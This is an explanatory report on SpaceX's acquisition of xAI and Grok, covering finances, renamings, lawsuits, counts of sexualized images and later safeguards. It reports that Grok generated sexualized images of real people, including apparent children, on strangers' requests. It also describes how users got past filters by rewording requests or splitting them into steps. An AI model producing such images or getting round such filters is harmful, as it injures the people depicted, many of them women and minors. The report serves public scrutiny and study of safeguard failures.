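# Grok's safety and legal liabilities at SpaceX after the xAI acquisition

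## What did SpaceX take over when it bought xAI?

Grok is an AI chatbot that answers typed requests with text, pictures or short videos. It is made by xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. Since March 2025 xAI has also owned X, the social network formerly called Twitter. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI, acquiring both Grok and X. By then, the first official investigations were already open, and people had used Grok on a large scale over the new year to undress strangers, including children, in photographs.

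### The products

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) uses "Grok" to mean a family of AI models, but in the lawsuits and to most users it means the chatbot that runs on those models. The amendment is a version of the prospectus that a company must file with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.

xAI released Grok in November 2023 and added Grok Imagine, a tool for making and editing images and short videos, on 4 August 2025. One setting in Grok Imagine, Spicy mode, allows more sexual output than the standard one. The launch date of Grok Imagine comes from the City of Baltimore's *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), a consumer-protection complaint of 24 March 2026 that also describes in detail how people reached the tool. A complaint is one side's case, though on points like these there is little to dispute.

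Inside X, a user could open a tab for Grok, press an "edit image" button on a picture, or tag the @Grok account in a post. Tagging, which matters most for later events, let anyone reply to a stranger's photograph with an instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same public thread. Grok also has its own app and website, where a user can upload a photograph, alter it, and animate it into a clip of 6 to 15 seconds with sound, without any of this passing through a public thread on X. The City of Baltimore alleges, citing a WIRED investigation, that the app and website produced far more explicit material than the chatbot on X did. Blocking tagging inside X does not by itself restrict the app.

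SpaceX counted about 550 million monthly active users across Grok and X at 31 March 2026, of whom about 117 million had used Grok's AI features. The count takes in registered users only. It is an estimate, because SpaceX has to match sign-ins to avoid counting a person twice who uses both services. (News coverage has muddled it a little: Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, attaches the 550 million to a twelve-month period. In the prospectus the twelve months belong to a looser number, the 1.3 billion accounts that were active at some point in the year, which may include bots.)

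Three months earlier, the two monthly figures were 520 million and 89 million. Grok's audience grew by nearly a third in the quarter that began with the image scandal, but the totals don't show how many people came for the pictures. Paying subscribers to Grok itself roughly doubled, from about 0.9 million to 1.9 million, although the later count includes a basic subscription, SuperGrok Lite, that does not appear in the earlier one.

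### Two terms from the lawsuits

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of children, including AI-made ones where the law covers them. Consent has no bearing on whether an image is CSAM. A non-consensual intimate image is a sexual or nude image of a real person, genuine or AI-made, that someone created or shared without that person's consent.

Much of the public argument uses a vaguer phrase, "sexualized images", which can make it unclear which of the three a number refers to. The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and both Baltimore and the state of Oregon rely on it. According to Silverman, the group estimated from a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that there were about 3 million sexualized images on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Many of those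 pictures would probably meet one of the legal definitions, but others, such as a picture of an adult in a bikini, might not, depending on the wording of each country's law.

### The purchase

Musk controlled both companies in each of the two mergers that brought X and xAI into SpaceX. He had bought Twitter for about $44 billion in late 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. On 28 March 2025, xAI bought X for about $33 billion, paying entirely in shares. SpaceX then bought xAI, also in shares, in a deal that took effect on 2 February 2026, the day Musk announced it. *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026) reports that SpaceX and xAI had separate lawyers, but Musk was chief executive of both.

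SpaceX and xAI did not disclose the terms of the deal, according to *xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and the available figures come from press reports. *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the combined company was worth $1.25 trillion and each xAI share $526.59. The total consists of about $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI. Neither company's shares traded on a stock exchange at the time, and Musk controlled both, so the split is best read as the companies' own valuation.

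xAI did not dissolve into its buyer. It became a subsidiary, and whether a parent has to pay for what its subsidiary did is a separate legal question.

Musk's announcement focused on data centres in orbit. He argued that the Earth cannot supply enough electricity for AI, but that satellites in near-constant sunlight could. He listed X among the assets as a "real-time information and free speech platform" but, as Gerut noted, did not mention Grok. Neither company immediately answered her request for comment. By that date, several countries had blocked the chatbot. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation in mid-January, as MLex's *X Corp.'s Grok under investigation by California AG* (2026) reported at the time. Omitting Grok can hardly have hidden the scandal, which had been in the news for a month, but it fits a sales pitch that emphasised computing power over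 the chatbot. In its prospectus four months later, SpaceX described Grok as "a core pillar" of its mission.

### The accounts

Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test*, written when the deal was new, described xAI as "cash-burning" but gave no figures, which came later in the prospectus. SpaceX reports xAI and X together as its "AI segment". The segment's revenue comes from advertising on X, subscriptions to X and Grok, data licences, and fees from developers who build on Grok.

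In 2025 that segment had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. It also spent $12.7 billion on capital projects, mostly data centres. By a crude measure, it used about $14 billion in cash, more than four times its revenue. That figure adds capital spending to the segment's adjusted loss of $1.2 billion, which excludes depreciation and some other costs. Spending accelerated in the first three months of 2026, when the segment had revenue of $818 million, an operating loss of $2.5 billion and capital spending of $7.7 billion.

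The rest of SpaceX, its rocket and satellite-internet businesses, made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion in 2025, but the AI segment turned that into a loss of $2.6 billion for the whole group. SpaceX did not own xAI in 2025, but because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX restated its earlier results as if they had already been one business.

Debt is harder to assign to xAI alone. Interest cost the whole group $664 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $447 million a year earlier. SpaceX attributed the increase mainly to new borrowing by the company and to financing arrangements the AI segment entered into during the quarter.

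SpaceX took over two giant data centre complexes that xAI had built in and around Memphis, Tennessee. COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II have about one gigawatt of computing power between them, and may turn out to be worth more than the chatbot. In May 2026 Anthropic, a rival AI developer, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity there until May 2029. At the full rate, that is $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI segment's total revenue in 2025. The income is far from certain, because either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months.

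SpaceX published all this because it was about to go public. In the 3 June 2026 version of its prospectus, it offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected price of $135 each, or about $75 billion, to be listed on Nasdaq under the symbol SPCX. Musk expected to keep about 82 percent of the votes. Since the listing in June, public investors in SpaceX have also owned part of Grok and been exposed to its legal troubles.

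### The names

The AI business has had three names in 2026. Musk said in May that xAI would stop being a separate company under SpaceX, and on 6 July its account on X announced the new name SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 4 October he said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump had called for that term. Musk gave no date for the change, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026), but by 23 November the company was answering journalists as SpaceXSI.

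Separate legal companies still exist underneath the brand, whatever Musk meant in May. The lawsuit that Oregon announced on 23 November has four defendants: SpaceX itself (Space Exploration Technologies Corp.), X Corp., and two companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence, one a corporation and the other an LLC. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) identifies SpaceX Super Intelligence as the former xAI. The two Super Intelligence companies are therefore almost certainly X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC, the companies in the earlier lawsuits, renamed. The Oregon Department of Justice's press release on the new lawsuit, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), still uses "xAI" to mean the AI and social media subsidiaries together.

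| Company | Role | Change of name |
|---|---|---|
| Space Exploration Technologies Corp. | SpaceX, the parent company, a Texas corporation | None |
| X.AI Holdings LLC | Holding company for the xAI group, which SpaceX bought | X.AI Holdings Corp. before the merger |
| X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC | Nevada companies that develop and run Grok | SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC by November 2026 |
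| X Corp. | Nevada company that owns and runs the X platform | None since the purchase |
| X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC) | Provides X in the UK; under investigation by Ofcom, the British communications regulator | None since the purchase |

Plaintiffs have sued different companies on this list. The three plaintiffs in *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), a proposed class action filed in federal court in California on 16 March 2026, sued only the two companies that run Grok. Eight days later, Baltimore sued those two plus X Corp. and SpaceX. Oregon sued the same four in November, and Virginia filed a similar suit against SpaceX and its subsidiaries.

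In its answer to the two states, which Silverman quotes at length, SpaceXSI says sexual content involving minors "has no place on X or in Grok", and neither do explicit pictures of real people who did not agree to them. The company blames users who broke its terms of service and tried to get around its safeguards, and says it tightened those safeguards promptly once the misuse came to light.

### Timeline

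| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2025 | xAI buys X |
| 4 August 2025 | xAI launches Grok Imagine |
| 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026 | Period of the 3 million estimate, at the height of the image scandal |
| Mid-January 2026 | First investigations, California's among them |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI |
| 16 and 24 March 2026 | The *Jane Doe 1* plaintiffs, then Baltimore, file suit |
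| 3 June 2026 | SpaceX files the second amendment to its prospectus |
| June 2026 | SpaceX lists on the stock market |
| 6 July 2026 | xAI becomes SpaceXAI |
| 4 October 2026 | Musk announces the name SpaceXSI |
| 23 November 2026 | Oregon and Virginia announce their lawsuits |

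## What did Grok do with people's photographs, and on what scale?

People were using Grok to undress strangers in photographs more than seven months before the scandal broke. Maiberg (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, reported the practice in the technology publication 404 Media on 6 May 2025. A researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat had noticed X users replying to women's photographs and asking Grok for a version with less clothing. Newcombe wrote in Gizmodo that Grok refused requests for complete nudity but would put the woman in lingerie or a bikini and post the result in the same thread. Dozens of people appeared to be doing this, and the practice seemed to have caught on first in Kenya.

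Later that month Grok was refusing such requests, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. So xAI could evidently make Grok refuse them, at least for a while.

In August 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine with its Spicy mode. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported that the tool generally allowed pictures of real people, with a few extra limits, such as not generating images of a pregnant Donald Trump. The same month, civil society groups warned in a letter that xAI was one small step from a flood of non-consensual deepfakes, or realistic fake images of real people. Tyler Johnston of the AI watchdog The Midas Project, who signed the letter, recalled in Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) that they had warned Grok's image generator was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be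 weaponized".

### The surge

Requests for Grok to undress people in photographs grew throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies algorithms. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 29 December X gave users a new feature for altering photographs. The feature made it easier to create such images. Grok had already been able to make them and post them on X since the launch of Grok Imagine, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026).

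On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many.

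Musk's posts probably sped up a rise that was already fast. Conger and colleagues date the explosion of interest to the posts, and the timing fits, but the new editing feature had arrived two days earlier and the rise seems to have begun before he posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January. If that total is comparable with the Times's 4.4 million, Grok posted up to 200,000 images on 29 and 30 December alone, which would be well over half of the 311,762.

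The flood on X subsided after 8 January, when X began to restrict the tool.

### What Musk and xAI said at first

On 2 January, French ministers reported X to prosecutors over content they called "manifestly illegal". The same day, Musk posted laugh-cry emojis under bikini edits of famous people, including himself. xAI had already replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Reuters asked about sexualized images of children on the platform.

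Grok's own account, by contrast, posted an apology for sexualized images of two young girls. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes another post, which said "we" were urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards." Neither post is good evidence of what the company thought or did, because the account carries a chatbot's output, and a chatbot can produce an apology without anyone at xAI having written or approved it.

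In his first substantive statement, on 3 January, Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". TechSpot reported that X repeated this warning and added that it removes illegal material, suspends the accounts responsible and works with the police. Three days later, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recalls that Musk also praised the spike in use.

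The 3 January statement treats the user as the offender and Grok as the instrument. SpaceXSI still held that position in November.

### Why the design mattered

Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, but Reuters noted that they were mostly on niche websites and Telegram channels and usually required some effort or money. On X, a user only had to post a short public reply tagging @Grok. With a standalone chatbot, the user makes an image privately and then decides whether to share it. Tagging @Grok removed that step, and the person shown and her followers were likely to see the result.

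On New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself with her cat. The next day she saw in her notifications that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She assumed it would refuse. Soon, nearly naked pictures of her were circulating on X, and when she protested there, more users asked Grok for worse ones.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for AI Forensics, analyzed 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of cases the person calling on Grok had not written the post they were replying to. The 97.5% figure doesn't measure how common the abuse was, because it covers every use of Grok, including ordinary questions, and only about a quarter of the mentions asked for an image.

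Bouchaud also estimated the gender of the people making the requests. Among those whose profile picture showed a face, 83% looked male, and first names gave almost the same result. Fewer than a third of accounts had a usable face or name, so the proportion among the rest could differ.

Most of the people depicted were not famous. AI software recognised public figures in only 6% of the 20,000 Grok images that Bouchaud collected alongside the posts. The well-known targets included Kamala Harris and Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch. Men were targets too, often for ridicule. Data gathered by CIR, an investigative non-profit, included requests to make men look grotesque or turn them into ethnic caricatures, as well as sexual requests.

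### How many images?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate sampled 20,000 of the 4.62 million images and sorted them with the help of an AI tool. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 were sexualized, including 101 that probably showed children. Each sampled image represents 231 on X, so the estimated totals are 3.0 million sexualized images and 23,300 that probably showed children. Over the eleven days, Grok averaged about 190 sexualized images a minute, including one that probably showed a child every 41 seconds.

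The group published its totals to the last digit (3,002,712 and 23,338), which is more precision than a sample can give. Another random sample would probably have put the larger figure within about 30,000 of 3 million. The smaller figure rests on only 101 pictures and could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Both ranges assume the sorting was right. If the AI tool was wrong about one picture in a hundred, always in the same direction, the total would shift by 46,000.

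The definition of a sexualized image matters more than either kind of error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the definition, which covers sexual poses, imagery of sexual fluids, and anyone in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", so an ordinary beach picture would count. The group also did not look at the users' requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether Grok had altered a real person's picture or invented someone, whether the original already showed a swimsuit, or whether the person shown had agreed. The Journal, an Irish news site, noted that the group gave no figure for images made without consent.

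The 3 million figure counts pictures under a broad definition, and nobody can convert it into a number of victims or of non-consensual intimate images. But a narrower legal definition would not necessarily exclude most of them. CIR's *Grok'd* notes that UK law already forbids sharing AI-made images that expose breasts, buttocks or genitals without consent, including through underwear or transparent clothing. Images of that type were the most common in CIR's data.

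Conger and colleagues took 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, used one AI model to find the ones showing women and another to judge whether those were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts were sexualized images of women. Applied to 4.4 million posts, that share gives at least 1.8 million such images.

The Times's figure of 1.8 million counts only pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 3 million includes almost 2 million pictures of women, over a period two days longer, so the two teams came close to agreeing despite using different tools. Most of the Center's remaining million were presumably pictures of men. That is a larger share than in Bouchaud's late-December sample, where 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. The fashion for bikini edits of Musk and other famous men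 may explain part of the change.

Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, analysed the images that @Grok posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Her much-quoted figure, reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), was about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, some 84 times the output of the five leading deepfake websites. According to TechSpot, she put the sexualized share of Grok's images at 85%. Those two numbers imply that she saw about 7,900 images an hour, or 190,000 in the day, while the Times's total works out at nearly 490,000 a day. Her collection was probably incomplete, which would make her hourly count too low. It may also have been tilted towards sexual images, which would make her percentage too high.

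Reuters reviewed a much smaller sample, the public requests sent to Grok during ten minutes around midday, US Eastern time, on 2 January. It found 102 attempts to put people in photographs into bikinis, most of them aimed at young women. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. That is at least 27% of the attempts, but the true rate could be a good deal higher because most of the requests vanished from X within 90 minutes. Reuters said it could not determine the full scale of the surge. Its review is still useful because it started from requests about photographs, which the larger estimates ignored, and so shows Grok altering pictures that people had supplied.

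CIR gathered just over 1,640 requests from a single hour on 7 January. About 72% concerned women, and 98% of those were sexual. CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, which guarantees that abusive ones will dominate, so the percentages describe the abuse rather than all use of Grok. More than half of the requests used similar or repeated wording, so CIR concluded that X could have easily blocked many of them.

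### How many showed children?

Results on images of children vary much more widely. Bouchaud used a Google AI model to estimate the age of the people in his 20,000 images, and about 400 images, or 2%, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics added a note to its follow-up that these people were not necessarily in minimal clothing, but several later accounts wrongly treated the 2% as the share of sexualized images of children. Bouchaud also checked the images by eye and identified 30 that showed young or very young girls and women in minimal clothing, mostly bikinis or transparent garments.

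Some of the images showed children under five. In most of the other examples, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless. Other users, apparently men, then asked in the replies for sexual or degrading versions, which Grok produced.

The two samples are the same size. Bouchaud's 30 images are 0.15% of his, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 101 are 0.5% of its own. Applied to 4.62 million images, those shares would give about 7,000 and 23,000 sexualized pictures of young people. Bouchaud's 2% for young people in any kind of clothing would give 92,000. These projections only show how much the estimate depends on which images are counted. Bouchaud made no such projection, and he warned against generalising beyond his data, which end on 1 January, before most of the surge.

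Judging age from a picture also introduces error. The women in Bouchaud's sample had a median apparent age of 22.5, and 92% looked younger than 30. With so many faces close to 18, an AI model that underestimates age by a year or two will classify many adults as minors, and one that overestimates it will classify many minors as adults. The category "18 or younger" also includes 18-year-olds, who are legally adults. The Independent reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted only those "clearly under the age of 18", which excludes doubtful cases. Its researchers also took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, so their count may have missed some of the worst images.

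The 23,000 figure is also not an estimate of CSAM. One of the 101 pictures was a schoolgirl's selfie that someone had used Grok to turn into a bikini picture. Whether such an image counts as CSAM depends on the country and on details such as the pose. About 29% of the 101 were still on X on 15 January, according to Engadget, and some images could still be opened at their direct URLs after X removed the posts.

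### Why the counts differ

Converted to a common rate, the counts of sexualized images and requests look like this:

| Source of the count | Period | What it covers | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, in The Decoder | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of anyone, swimwear included | 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of women | 8,300 |
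| Genevieve Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Suggestive or "nudifying" images | 6,700 |
| CIR | One hour, 7 January | Requests found by keyword | 1,640 |
| Reuters | Ten minutes, 2 January | Bikini edits that Grok made in full or in part | 170 |

Much of the spread comes from how the researchers collected their material. The three high figures come from bulk collections of Grok's images. CIR and Reuters worked from requests they could find, which missed anything phrased unusually or already deleted, and Reuters also looked early in the surge, so their figures are minimums.

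Even the lower of the bulk counts is very large, and Oh's hourly rate, sustained for nine days, would give 1.4 million images. It is therefore safe to say that Grok posted more than a million sexualized images on X in under two weeks, most of them of women, and that they made up roughly half of everything it posted, possibly more. It is also safe to say that some showed children, since two research groups each found dozens of such images in samples of 20,000, and that there were at least thousands of them on X. Nobody has measured how many real people appeared in the sexualized images or how many of them had agreed. Grok was answering strangers in nearly all the threads Bouchaud collected, which suggests that few had.

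### Musk's claim about naked images of children

On 14 January Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked pictures of minors made with Grok. That claim covers only naked images, and most of the images the researchers counted on X showed people in swimwear, underwear or transparent clothing. A picture of a child in a bikini can be abusive, and in some places illegal, but it falls outside his claim, so the figure of 23,000 does not show that his statement was false.

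Two other findings come much closer, and both were public before he spoke. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces CSAM online, had found sexualized and topless imagery of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum. Its analysts judged the images criminal under UK law. In The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026), the head of the charity's hotline said only that the imagery "appears to have been created" with Grok. NBC News' *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports that the forum's users named Grok as the source. Those users could have been wrong or boasting.

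The other finding came from Grok's separate website. On 7 January WIRED published a review by AI Forensics of about 800 images and videos recovered from the site. Almost 10%, or about 80, appeared to show very young, photorealistic people in sexual activity. The link to Grok is strong, but the ages are uncertain because the reviewers judged them by appearance and the people may not exist. The 10% figure also doesn't apply to Grok's output in general, because AI Forensics could examine only what outsiders could reach. The group later reviewed 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity. It again found people it suspected were minors, and reported that material to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that handles reports of CSAM.

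Musk may have been telling the truth about what he knew, since no public evidence shows what he had read by 14 January. But "literally zero" poorly describes what Grok had made. Trained analysts had found illegal images that probably came from Grok, and outside researchers had found apparent sexual images of minors on Grok's website. Neither group published a case in which both the subject's age and the image's origin were beyond dispute.

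In its November 2026 statement, SpaceXSI no longer claims zero. It concedes, in the passage that Silverman quotes, that "some of these bad actors found ways to misuse Grok Imagine". It claims that they had to work around safeguards, but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough on X. The two accounts may partly describe different things, since SpaceXSI was talking about explicit images and AI Forensics mostly about people in minimal clothing. Users had few safeguards to get around for the bikini edits, which were the bulk of the scandal.

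## What was changed in Grok, and is it safer now?

Grok is probably harder to misuse on X than it was in early January 2026, but the improvement is much less certain on its separate website and app. xAI first limited image replies on X to paying users, then blocked certain edits there, and by March required a subscription for all of Grok Imagine. Outside testers got past the January measures within weeks, and in June journalists were still finding sexual deepfakes of real women on Grok's website. SpaceXSI has since described filters on both requests and finished images, but nobody outside the company seems to have tested them.

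### The paywall of 9 January

On 9 January the @Grok account began telling people who asked for a picture that they needed a paid subscription. Until then, X had offered image-making free, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The change covered only Grok's replies, so anyone could still use the "edit image" button on X, and the standalone app and website remained free.

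Limiting image generation to paying subscribers keeps out casual users, but the model had not changed, so a subscriber could type the same request as before and get the same picture. The British prime minister's spokesperson said X had turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service". Subscribers' card details should make offenders easier to trace, though the deepfakes expert Henry Ajder doubted this. He told Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, that people can give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that tracing someone helps only after the image exists.

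Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, was among the people whose photographs users had altered. She told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, which on X usually means they pay.

Even so, the paywall probably reduced the number of these images. The surge on X subsided at about the time the paywall began, several days before xAI blocked any particular kind of edit. Social Media Today credits the January changes as a group with the slowdown. Bad publicity and fading novelty may also have helped, and nobody has separated the effects.

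### The block of 14 January

In a post on 14 January, X's safety team announced "technological measures" to stop the @Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. This time the restriction also applied to paying users. TechSpot noted that the team announced in the same post that only subscribers could create or edit any images through the account.

Some coverage made the change sound broader than it was. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), for example, quotes a sentence from X that covers only one account on one platform. Elsewhere, DW reported, the company promised only to "geoblock" images of real people in bikinis or underwear, which means blocking them for users in places where such images are illegal.

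xAI was to do the same in the Grok app. According to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, people in the United States could still make the images there after the announcement. This did not necessarily break the promise, which depended on local law.

The results from Britain are harder to excuse. Harrison Dupré's timeline, *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (2026), records that WIRED, Bellingcat and The Verge all found the app and website still producing photorealistic nudes of real people on 15 January, including in the UK. The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the block was not yet working on X itself. The problem lasted too long to dismiss as a one-day delay in rolling out a change.

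Twelve days after the announcement, Grok digitally put a CBS reporter in a transparent bikini during a test described in CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent*. It did so in both the free app and the Grok tool for verified users on X. The test was run on a device in the UK, then repeated with a VPN that made the device appear to be in Belgium and the United States, with the same result. The reporter had consented, but Grok had no way to verify that.

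When asked about this, Grok replied that it did not know who was in the photograph and therefore treated the edit as "fictional/fun image editing". A chatbot's explanation of its own rules is poor evidence of what they are. If Grok did work that way, though, the safeguard was misdirected, because it would protect celebrities, whom the software can recognise, but not the private individuals who made up most of the people in AI Forensics' January sample.

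A test on a single photograph can show that a block fails, but not how often. After the new limits were introduced, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok dozens of controlled prompts, and Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) took the results to mean that the core pattern of abuse remained. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported The Verge's finding that Grok would still undress men, and judged that the changes stopped some of the more obvious requests but that creative wording could get around them. This is a modest improvement on the first week of January, when users didn't need creative wording.

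### Pressure through the app stores

Apple and Google could act faster than any court, because most people install the X and Grok apps from their app stores. Nolan reported that US senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján had urged both companies to remove the apps until Musk dealt with the images. Later in January, nearly 30 advocacy groups made the same request.

Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from its store. Removal would have affected the standalone app, which the January measures had mostly left unchanged, but people could still have used Grok's website, where much of the most explicit material appeared.

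### Subscribers only, from March

By 19 March Grok Imagine was available only to paying subscribers on the website and in the app, which closed the largest gap in the January paywall. Only a small share of people using Grok's AI features paid for it, so the restriction, if it held, shut out the great majority. Like the January paywall, however, it did not limit what subscribers could generate.

Sexual deepfakes of real people kept appearing. After an NBC report in April, X's safety team said it prohibited users from making explicit deepfakes without consent and from "using our tools to undress real people". In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok had broken the country's privacy law. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that a WIRED investigation published the same month found sexual deepfakes on Grok.com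 and identified several prominent women in them, including Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. xAI and X did not answer questions about the material. The images and videos disappeared from the site shortly afterwards, and X took down posts that linked to them.

The images left on Grok.com could date from before the March restriction, in which case the failure would be in removing old images rather than preventing new ones. Social Media Today, however, took WIRED's findings to show that Grok was still generating deepfake nudes on request. In either case, outsiders found the images before the company removed them.

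### How such safeguards work

A company that runs an image generator can intervene at several points, starting before release. Testers try to make the system misbehave, which is called red-teaming. Developers then fix what the testers find, or hold the product back.

Once the product is public, a separate program called a classifier can check each request and any attached photograph, estimate how likely the result is to break the rules, and block the request if the score is above a set threshold. Even a crude version that only looks for particular words would have caught many of the repetitive requests that CIR collected in January. But people rephrase their requests or split them into steps. Harrison Dupré's timeline cites an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day, which found that in the days before Christmas, a growing number of users were getting Grok to make a picture of someone scantily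 clad and then telling it to make the clothes transparent. A filter that checks each message separately can allow both requests.

The developer can also train the model to refuse, by showing it many examples of requests it should turn down. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which describes the model and its tests, lists CSAM among the subjects on which xAI trained Grok 4 to refuse requests. This training generalises to new wording better than a word list does, but users can sometimes defeat it with a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get the model to comply anyway.

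A second classifier can check the finished picture before the user sees it. This layer is the hardest to bypass by rewording a request, because it can work from the image alone. It can detect nudity fairly well, but age is harder to determine, as the disputed January counts showed, and a picture doesn't show whether its subject consented. The company therefore has to either block all images of real people in revealing clothing or accept that some of the subjects never agreed.

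In a letter that the Washington State Attorney General's Office published, 35 attorneys general of US states and territories asked xAI to let X users decide whether Grok may edit what they post. That would have helped Julie Yukari, the musician whose New Year's Eve photograph strangers altered, but it wouldn't protect someone whose picture another person uploads.

No filter catches everything, and when a tool produces many images, even a small failure rate lets many through. At the rate the New York Times measured in January, Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day. A filter that stopped 99% of them would still have let through about 2,000 a day. A stricter setting lowers that number but also refuses more harmless requests from paying customers, such as a holiday photograph or a swimwear advertisement.

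After an image has been made, the company can still suspend the account and report the user to the police or, in the United States, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports of suspected child exploitation to investigators. According to the Oregon complaint, as Silverman summarises it, xAI has sent the center more than 135,000 reports since the start of 2025, but fewer than 13,500 were initially actionable because the rest lacked information that investigators needed. Harrison Dupré calls the other 90 percent "completely useless", which is slightly stronger than "not initially actionable". But reports that give investigators nothing to work with do little to deter users. In July, xAI also sued a user whom it accused of making CSAM with Grok.

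### Were the standard measures missing?

In the November statement that Silverman quotes, SpaceXSI blames users for evading its safeguards. It says that it tightened the safeguards promptly and keeps adjusting them as abusers change tactics, and that classifiers check both the user's request and the finished image.

Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate versions of nearly every measure just described: red-teaming before release, filters on prompts and outputs, independent evaluation, and monitoring of how people get around restrictions. Virginia goes further, alleging that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to push a lagging product, according to its complaint as quoted in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

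These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they may describe different times. SpaceXSI describes its classifiers in the present tense and does not say when it introduced them. The filters could work in November 2026 even if they were weak or absent in December 2025, and the states' case is largely about how the companies designed and launched the product.

Virginia's phrase "stripped out" implies that xAI removed protections it already had. The timing gives this some support, since Grok began refusing requests to undress people in photographs in May 2025 but carried them out in enormous numbers seven months later. But xAI may simply have been careless, building a new image tool without adding the old refusals. Internal records could show which happened. New Mexico, which sued on 1 December, alleges that the companies ignored warnings from their own staff, according to MadRobot's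 *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). If the state can prove that, the companies will find it much harder to argue that they were only careless.

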